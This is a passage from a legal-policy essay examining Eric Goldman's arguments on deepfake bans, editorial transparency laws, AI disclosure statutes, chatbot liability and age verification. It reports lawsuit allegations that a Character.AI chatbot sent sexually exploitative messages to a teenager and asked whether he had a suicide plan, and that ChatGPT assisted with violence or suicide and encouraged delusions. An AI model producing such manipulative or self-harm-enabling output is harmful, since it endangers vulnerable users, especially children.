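EPIC and Common Cause, a group that campaigns on voting and elections, defended AB 2839 as a narrow law against knowing deception. Their best point is that the law did not cover fakes too crude to pass as real. Fact-checkers can also do little about a convincing fake that appears the night before a vote, which strengthens the case for the law.

But checking whether a speaker knew the content was false is a poor way to separate liars from satirists. Kohls knew that Harris had never said those words, just as every parodist knows the material is made up. A law would have to depend on whether the speaker meant viewers to believe the fake, and a "parody" label would then be good evidence that he didn't. AB 2839 instead made satirists use the state's disclaimer, which Mendez thought would "kill the joke".

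A stricter test of intent can at least make a law harder to challenge, as a Minnesota case shows. In December 2025 a federal judge held that X had no standing to sue over the state's ban on political deepfakes, because the company had not shown that it ever spreads them knowingly or in order to hurt a candidate. The judge did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Goldman lists the case among the courts' failures to stop state censorship, but if the law does not apply to platforms that only host a video, it threatens them much less than AB 2655 did.

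### Disclosure as censorship

Goldman has criticized at greater length editorial transparency laws, which make publishers or online services disclose how they decide what to publish. Florida requires social media companies to publish their standards and give users a "thorough rationale" for removing their posts. Texas requires statistics on removals. New York requires networks to post a policy on "hateful conduct". In *Talk Notes on the Constitutionality of Transparency Requirements for Internet Services*, Goldman says these laws appeal to legislators because they avoid the usual deadlock, in which Democrats want platforms to remove more and Republicans want them to remove less.

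Goldman (2022), in *The Constitutionality of Mandating Editorial Transparency*, argues that problems arise when the state checks whether a disclosure is accurate. Suppose a platform reports that it removed 10,000 posts for hate speech. To test the figure, an official has to read those posts, and probably some that the platform kept, and decide which were hateful. A platform that expects this inspection will adjust its decisions to please whoever is in office, so the state changes what people can read without ordering a removal.

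Retaliation by state officials is a real danger. After Twitter banned President Trump, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton demanded its internal records on content moderation. Twitter told a court that the demand made its employees think twice before writing anything down about moderation. However, Paxton used the state's general law against deceptive trade practices, so he would still have that power if every editorial transparency law were struck down.

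Goldman accepts most other disclosure rules. A nutrition label might embarrass a soda company into using less sugar, but that changes the soda, not anyone's speech. If a transparency report embarrasses a publisher into running different articles, the government has influenced the press. He also accepts tax and securities disclosures, even from publishers, because they don't steer editorial decisions.

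### The Zauderer test

States defend these laws with Zauderer, a 1985 Supreme Court case. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require the missing information. It said a state may make advertisers disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of their services if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. This test is far easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny.

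Goldman (2023), in *Zauderer and Compelled Editorial Transparency*, finds four conditions in that passage. The rule must apply to advertising, and the information must be purely factual, uncontroversial, and about the terms on which the business offers its services. By his count, the Supreme Court has upheld a disclosure rule under the test only twice, in Zauderer and in a 2010 case about advertisements for debt relief.

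He argues that editorial transparency laws fail every condition. A report that a company writes only because the law requires it is not an advertisement. Last year's removal statistics are not terms of service, because a company that publishes them promises users nothing about next year. His best example is AB 587, a California law from 2022 that required social media companies to report on categories including "hate speech or racism", which it did not define. Goldman counted 161 figures that a company would have to produce. Deciding what belongs in each category takes judgment, and almost any decision will anger somebody.

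The argument from advertising is strong because the Court repeatedly referred to advertising. But Goldman reads "purely factual" too narrowly. He says the existence of a site's editorial policy may be purely factual, but its content is not. If a site has written down its rules, their wording is just as factual as their existence.

Goldman (2022) says in *My New Article Drops a Truth Bomb on Zauderer and Censorial Efforts* that without Zauderer, these laws would not be "automatically unconstitutional", but courts could finally have "the real discussion". In the 2023 article, he wants courts to give these laws the same scrutiny as direct restrictions on speech, which usually means strict scrutiny.

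### How the courts have responded

Federal appeals courts initially disagreed with him. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit applied Zauderer to the Texas law, and the Eleventh Circuit applied it to Florida's, although the Eleventh Circuit thought the duty to explain every decision was probably too burdensome. A California trial judge then used Zauderer to let AB 587 stand. AEI's *Social Media Platforms and the Undue Intrusiveness of Government-Compelled Transparency Mandates* criticises that ruling, quoting Goldman's description of Zauderer as a specialised test for specialised circumstances.

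In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit reversed the lower court's ruling in X Corp. v. Bonta. The judges held that the required reports on hate speech, extremism and similar categories were not commercial speech, because they made a company state its position on contested subjects. They therefore applied strict scrutiny, which they found this part of AB 587 would probably fail. The decision was a clear win for the view Goldman had been defending, but it covered only the reports on contested categories and did not rule out every disclosure requirement about moderation.

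The Supreme Court's decision that July in Moody v. NetChoice helped him less. The Court said that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to show, and his whole argument depends on that. But on the requirement that platforms explain individual removals, it told the lower courts to ask whether the disclosures unduly burden expression, citing Zauderer. The Court did not take up his view that the Zauderer test doesn't apply, though Goldman (2023) had filed a brief in the case that drew on both of his articles.

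The Court also sent the Texas and Florida cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might cover. A challenger who wants a whole law struck down must now address its constitutional uses as well as its unconstitutional ones. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Says Florida’s Social Media Law Is “Literally Impossible” To Obey*, reports that Florida's law was still awaiting trial in June 2026, five years after a judge first blocked it. Goldman calls Moody an "unfortunate gift to bad legislators" because it makes a broad and confusing law harder to challenge. Mendez admitted that some uses of AB 2839 would be constitutional, but still struck it down because the unconstitutional ones would regularly outweigh them.

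### Who needs the information?

Supporters of disclosure reply that the public cannot judge powerful companies without information that only the companies have. Thompson (2026) wants one transparency standard for all similar platforms, and expects it to show that companies make most moderation decisions in good faith. A single standard would partly answer Goldman's complaint that readers cannot compare statistics when every platform defines its categories differently, and companies would not have to build a new reporting system for each state. But somebody would have to write the official definition of hate speech, and officials could still punish companies whose numbers they disliked.

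In his talk notes, Goldman considers other ways to get the information, including independent audits and legal protection for researchers who collect data from websites. He warns that these may not work either. Protecting researchers looks the most promising, since it doesn't require the platform to say anything or the state to inspect the platform's files. But outsiders can't collect posts that a platform has already removed.

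In *I Filed an Amicus Brief Against New York's Editorial Transparency Law*, Goldman (2023) adds that he and TechFreedom could find no comparable duty on offline publishers except broadcasters, who have weaker First Amendment rights. That should make courts cautious, but no newspaper ever handled millions of submissions a day from strangers. In *New Article*, the post announcing the 2022 paper, Goldman predicted that his position would be unpopular with academics and advocacy groups who are normally his allies.

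### From social media to AI models

California has also written disclosure laws for AI. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most advanced models, but Newsom vetoed it. A milder version, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. Goldman does not seem to have published a view on either SB 1047 or SB 53, so applying his argument to them requires inference.

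His theory of censorship probably would not apply to most of SB 53. If a developer has to reveal that its model gave testers useful help with a biological weapon, and then retrains the model out of embarrassment, it is acting much more like a soda company cutting sugar than a newspaper dropping a story. The theory would apply better to a law that made the developer explain how its chatbot answers questions about abortion, at least if courts decide that the answers are the developer's speech.

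SB 53 fares worse under his reading of Zauderer. A safety report is not an advertisement and doesn't set out the terms of a service, so under his four conditions the lenient test would not apply. Some safety disclosures also involve judgment. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed that developers disclose when a model passes a capability threshold, and experts could easily disagree about whether one has. Goldman writes that when a commercial disclosure fails the conditions, "a different scrutiny applies", but he argues for strict scrutiny only where the disclosure is editorial. SB 53 might therefore be upheld even if the lenient test doesn't apply.

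AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, fits his theory better. In his 2023 article, Goldman counts disclosure of the source material behind a publisher's output as a form of editorial transparency, and training data shapes everything a chatbot writes. An attorney general who thought a chatbot was biased could use the summary to demand to know why the developer chose some newspapers and left out others. Applying his theory to AB 2013 is also an inference from his work on social media, and one argument against it is that a list of datasets is much more clearly factual than a count of racist posts.

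xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is challenging AB 2013 in court. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal held that the law probably does not violate the First Amendment, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). The case is now before the Ninth Circuit, which decided X Corp. v. Bonta. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that transparency laws remain viable, but that their exact wording matters more than many policymakers assume.

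Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On*, whose writers filed a brief defending the law, argues that businesses need the information as much as consumers do. A company that uses AI to screen job applicants may face a discrimination suit, and it can't assess that risk if it knows nothing about the training data. This is a better argument than the usual one about social media users, because a business can respond to what it learns by choosing another product. But a high-level summary may be too vague for an employer to judge whether a hiring tool is biased.

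According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, the appeal could weaken other disclosure laws even if SpaceXAI loses. For example, the Ninth Circuit might uphold AB 2013 under a tougher test than Zauderer, and the next company to sue could then use that test against SB 53.

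## What does he say about chatbots, children and free speech?

The dispute over AB 2013 concerns what a state may make an AI company disclose, while Garcia v. Character Technologies raised the more basic question of whether a chatbot's output is speech at all. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users create and chat with fictional characters. He became attached to one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and in 2024 he killed himself. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that autumn. Bomboy (2025), in *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, reports her claim that sexually exploitative and abusive messages led to his anxiety, depression and suicide. She also sued Google, where engineers had first built the underlying model.

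On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go forward. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she accepted that the company could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive speech. The company asked for permission to appeal immediately, which FIRE supported in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, but Conway refused. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court decided whether the output was speech.

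Conway put off deciding whether chatbot outputs are speech until the two sides had gathered evidence. Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project overstate her ruling when they write that she concluded the outputs lack the human intent that speech requires.

### Whose speech is it?

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman (2025) calls Conway's doubt "clearly, categorically, unambiguously wrong", because speech means stringing words together. He sees the open question as who the speaker is. He also objects to her remark that a chatbot is not a "person" with constitutional rights. Garcia had sued two companies, which do have First Amendment rights, and nobody had claimed such rights for the chatbot.

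EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology, another digital-rights group, argued in a joint brief that AI outputs can express the choices of both developers and users. For example, a developer may tell the people who rate a model's answers to reward answers that match the scientific consensus on climate change and mark down answers that deny it. Developers also select the training data and write the model's standing instructions, and users add their own instructions. FIRE compares AI to any other tool that people use to express themselves.

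Three youth organisations, Encode, Design It For Us and Young People's Alliance, filed a brief on the other side. Grigic explains in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case* that they argued a language model generates text by statistical methods, without human intent or a purpose to express anything. They compared this with copyright law, which does not protect works that no human wrote. Garcia's lawyers cited a 1980s appeal about Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners said a business licence requirement violated free speech. The judges said Blackie was not a person and so the Bill of Rights did not protect him. Character Technologies replied that a humorous footnote about a cat had nothing to do with the rights of listeners.

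EFF's example works well for climate change, where the developer has taken a position. It works less well for one message in a months-long role-play, which no employee planned and perhaps none would have approved. The copyright comparison has a weakness too, because copyright rewards authors, while the First Amendment also stops the government from controlling what people read. EFF warns that if outputs had no protection, officials could ban chatbots that criticise them.

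The right to receive speech deals with that danger without anyone having to identify an author. Goldman understands why the company relied on this right, because saying that it publishes the outputs might hurt it in a defamation case. But he thinks the company gave up some of its strongest arguments by doing so. He is also "extremely uncomfortable" celebrating a listener's rights when the listener was allegedly addicted to the messages and used them for self-harm.

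Matthew Bergman, whose law firm also represents families suing Character.AI, says in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) that the idea that a child has a constitutional right to "sexual grooming by a mechanistic predator" is repugnant. Law professor Mary Anne Franks adds that threats, incitement and sexual exploitation can still be unprotected even when they are speech. Volokh worries that juries could end up deciding whether it was unreasonable for *Romeo and Juliet* to make teenage suicide look romantic.

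Volokh's example leaves out that a chatbot is responding to one child, who may have just mentioned suicide, whereas Shakespeare's play is the same for every reader. In Garcia, the chatbot allegedly asked the boy whether he "had a plan". A court could accept that this was speech and still find the company liable if it held that the First Amendment does not protect that kind of exchange. Even EFF accepts that governments can regulate chatbots if the rules are tailored to the harm.

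### Suing over the design

Conway let the product liability claims proceed, without deciding whether outputs are speech, so far as they concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of age verification and reporting tools, and not the ideas expressed in it. Goldman calls that distinction "illusory". He treats design as part of a company's expression, as he later did with Instagram, and argues that nobody can explain what is wrong with an app's design without discussing what the app does. He also argued that an app could not be defective for failing to check ages, because the First Amendment barred the government from requiring such checks. Five weeks later, the Supreme Court rejected that premise for some sexual material, and Garcia's complaint included sexual conversations.

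His other objection is stronger. Garcia's complaint that the app had no way to report a dangerous conversation didn't depend on anything a character said. But she also had to show that the app's defects caused her son's death, and it is hard to see how a jury could decide that without reading the messages.

Goldman had the same objection to the March 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles. The plaintiff, known as KGM, said she was addicted to social media, and the jury assigned 70% of her damages to Meta and the rest to YouTube. In another trial, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million. Goldman (2026) estimates in *Content Regulation Archives* that the pending claims together could cost many tens of billions of dollars, enough to make companies rebuild their services. The changes would affect all users, including people who benefit from the current services and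 "didn't have any voice in the trial".

He also questions whether social media caused KGM's injuries. He says her life was "full of trauma", and some evidence suggested social media had helped her cope. He expects the companies to argue on appeal that product liability law does not apply to intangible services. He warns against reading too much into one verdict, because the jury was not unanimous and this was the first of three test trials in Los Angeles.

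His point about absent users would apply to many product cases, since a jury in a case about an unsafe car doesn't hear from the drivers who like it. It matters more here because changing the product also changes what people can read and say.

Product liability could be more dangerous for model makers than for social networks, because a model maker can't as easily argue that somebody else wrote the harmful words. After the Garcia ruling, Goldman told the legal news service MLex that if plaintiffs' lawyers can hold model makers liable for people's harms, "GenAI is done". In *Are Character.AI's conversations protected speech?* (Miller, 2025), he says that nobody can build a model without "the capability to commit harm". That is also true of cars, but carmakers generally pay only when the car was defective or they were careless. Courts could similarly ask whether a chatbot company had skipped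 a reasonable safeguard.

Goldman is more persuasive about the claims against Google. Conway let Garcia argue that Google was liable as a component maker, partly because it had contributed the underlying technology. If that theory succeeds, Goldman writes, a company that supplies a model could be liable for harm caused by any app built on it. Suppliers might then stop letting outside developers use their models, which would hurt small firms that can't afford to build their own. He added that the moratorium on state AI laws then before Congress might reduce the risk to the industry, depending on its final wording.

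Similar litigation continued after the settlement. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on October 14, 2026. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. The states mainly claim that OpenAI presented its products as safe, especially to parents, when they were harmful. They cite examples in which ChatGPT allegedly assisted with violence or suicide, encouraged delusions or gave dangerous medical advice.

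A court may be able to rule on a claim about OpenAI's own promises without deciding whether ChatGPT's output is speech. Goldman does not seem to have published a view on these suits. When Massachusetts made a similar claim about Instagram, he wrote that Meta could call its assurances "puffery", meaning praise too vague to be a false statement of fact. That defence is weaker if a company promised a particular safeguard and didn't provide it.

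### The case against age verification

Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations in November 2025, while families were suing it. Goldman has spent much more time on laws that force services to treat minors and adults differently. In *The “Segregate-and-Suppress” Approach to Regulating Child Safety Online*, Goldman (2025) uses "segregate-and-suppress" to describe laws that make online publishers check every reader's age and then restrict what minors can see or do. His examples include Texas's age checks for pornography sites, California's limits on addictive feeds for minors, and Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s.

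Goldman opposes all online age verification mandates, whatever method a law uses, and calls himself a "categorical 'no'" in *Why I Emphatically Oppose Online Age Verification Mandates*. He condensed that article into thirteen objections for a committee of New Zealand's parliament, as he describes in *My Testimony Against Mandatory Online Age Authentication*.

His first concern is privacy, for adults as well as children. A shop assistant who checks a driving licence looks at it and hands it back. A website that checks one has to create an electronic record, at least briefly, and may keep it to prove it obeyed the law. Hackers could steal that record, or a government could use it to trace what someone reads. A face scan avoids the licence, but it is least accurate for people close to the age limit. Services could also infer age from a person's online activity, but they would have to collect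 a great deal of data.

Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, finds similar problems with digital proofs of age. Bellovin (2025) asks how a site can know that the proof is genuine and belongs to the person presenting it, and whether the company that issued it can keep its database secure. Goldman's slides, *Age Verification, Free Speech, and Privacy*, list zero-knowledge proofs among the options. These use cryptography to show that someone is over 18 without revealing a name or birth date. If they become reliable and widely available, they could answer part of his privacy objection, so that objection is a weak basis for opposing every possible system. But if a law lets each site choose its method, sites may not choose the safest one.

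Age checks also discourage adults who are entitled to enter. Goldman's *More Data on Online Age Authentication Balk Rates* discusses an experiment by a team mostly from Carnegie Mellon University. For every type of age check except a simple checkbox and a vaguely described email check, at least 48% of participants gave up. Goldman admits that people might be more patient with a service they need than with an academic study. Even a much lower dropout rate would hurt a small website, which has to pay for the check before earning anything from the visitor. The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking Online Safety for Children* (2025) reports his prediction that some sites would cover the cost by charging for content that is now free.

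Goldman argues that these laws harm children. Supporters often cite a survey in which 21% of girls said that Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. Goldman points out that 37% said it made them feel better, and a ban would take Instagram away from both groups. Older teenagers could lose access to sex education or mental health information. A parental consent rule doesn't help a gay teenager whose parents refuse consent. Other teenagers would get around the check or move to riskier sites.

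Daniel (2026) replies in *Segregate-and-Suppress* that the two percentages don't cancel out. If Instagram slightly cheers up one girl and contributes to another's eating disorder, it makes no sense to count the two effects equally. Daniel also finds Goldman's alternatives thin. Goldman recommends teaching children digital skills, helping parents, funding research, protecting everyone's privacy and enforcing existing laws, but he doesn't make clear which laws he means. Both criticisms are fair. Goldman's better point is that a law based only on age doesn't distinguish the children a service hurts from other children, and that point doesn't require the benefits to outweigh the harms for every child.

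Legislators do have reasons to worry. Daniel cites studies linking social media to poor mental health, and several teenage suicides that people have connected to chatbots. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* names the Garcia case and Raine v. OpenAI, a suit over a 16-year-old's death, as two of the biggest stories behind the push for new laws. But it cites a survey by the child-safety group Common Sense Media in which 70% of teenagers had used generative AI.

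If the allegations are true, the lawsuits show that a chatbot can respond disastrously to a suicidal child, but not how often this happens or how chatbots affect most teenagers who use them. The lawsuits are therefore better evidence for rules on how a chatbot must respond to talk of suicide than for keeping all minors away from chatbots.

### What the Supreme Court decided

Goldman left the constitutional argument out of his article because the Supreme Court was about to rule on the Texas law. But in April 2025 he wrote elsewhere that every age verification mandate was "unambiguously unconstitutional", relying on the Court's 1997 decision on online speech and later rulings. He expected the Court to reject the lower court's approval of the Texas law, at least in part.

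He was wrong. On June 27, 2025, the Court upheld the law 6–3 in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton. The law requires commercial websites to verify users' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. *Screening Speech* (Easley, 2026) reports fines of up to $10,000 a day. The Court used intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. It reasoned that a state may keep such material from children, and that adults have no right to see it without first proving their age.

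That night, Goldman wrote in *Prof. Goldman’s Statement on the Supreme Court’s Demolition of the Internet* that the Court had "demolished the Internet". A few weeks later, in *Read the Published Version of My Paper Against Mandatory Online Age Authentication* (2025), he called the decision devastating but said that laws reaching beyond material obscene to minors remain open to challenge. EFF reads the ruling the same way.

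A later opinion supports this narrower reading. In August 2025 Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that Mississippi's age verification law for social media was probably unconstitutional, although the Court let the state enforce it while the case continued. So Paxton ruled out Goldman's claim that all such laws are unconstitutional. It did not settle whether a state can require age checks for a service that offers mostly ordinary conversation, but Goldman's policy objections apply either way.

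### Which chatbot laws would he object to?

Goldman does not seem to have published a view on California's SB 243 or AB 1064, Washington's HB 2225 or the federal GUARD Act, so we can only infer how his arguments apply to them. They would apply much more strongly to some of these measures than to others.

SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, does not require age verification, so most of Goldman's privacy objections don't apply. Companies must tell users that a companion chatbot is not human if they might otherwise be misled, and must have a protocol to prevent it from producing suicidal content. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user to take breaks and try to prevent sexually explicit images. This encourages companies not to find out who is a minor, an incentive Goldman has criticised in a federal children's privacy law. SB 243 also lets injured users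 sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which would worry him more than the disclosure requirement.

HB 2225 similarly requires disclosures and self-harm protocols without ordering companies to check every user's age. It also restricts manipulative techniques that prolong a minor's emotional attachment to a chatbot. Goldman's complaint about the line between design and content would matter more here. If a chatbot tells a child that it will be lonely when he logs off, the manipulative technique is the sentence itself. A state may have good reason to forbid that sentence, but if courts decide that chatbot outputs are speech, it would have to defend the rule as a restriction on speech.

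AB 1064 would have gone further by barring companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying it might lead to a total ban for minors. Goldman had told MLex that a model that can't do harm is impossible, and the bill came close to requiring one. A company that couldn't meet the standard would have had to exclude children, and to do that reliably it would have needed to know which users were children.

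The GUARD Act is the clearest example of segregate-and-suppress. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in October 2025. That version would ban companion chatbots for minors and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age with more than a self-reported birth date. All of Goldman's objections would apply, and the privacy risk could be worse than on a pornography site because a company might hold both proof of a user's identity and months of their private conversations. Paxton might support age checks for sexual role-play, but it gives little support for requiring adults to prove their age before asking a chatbot about their taxes.
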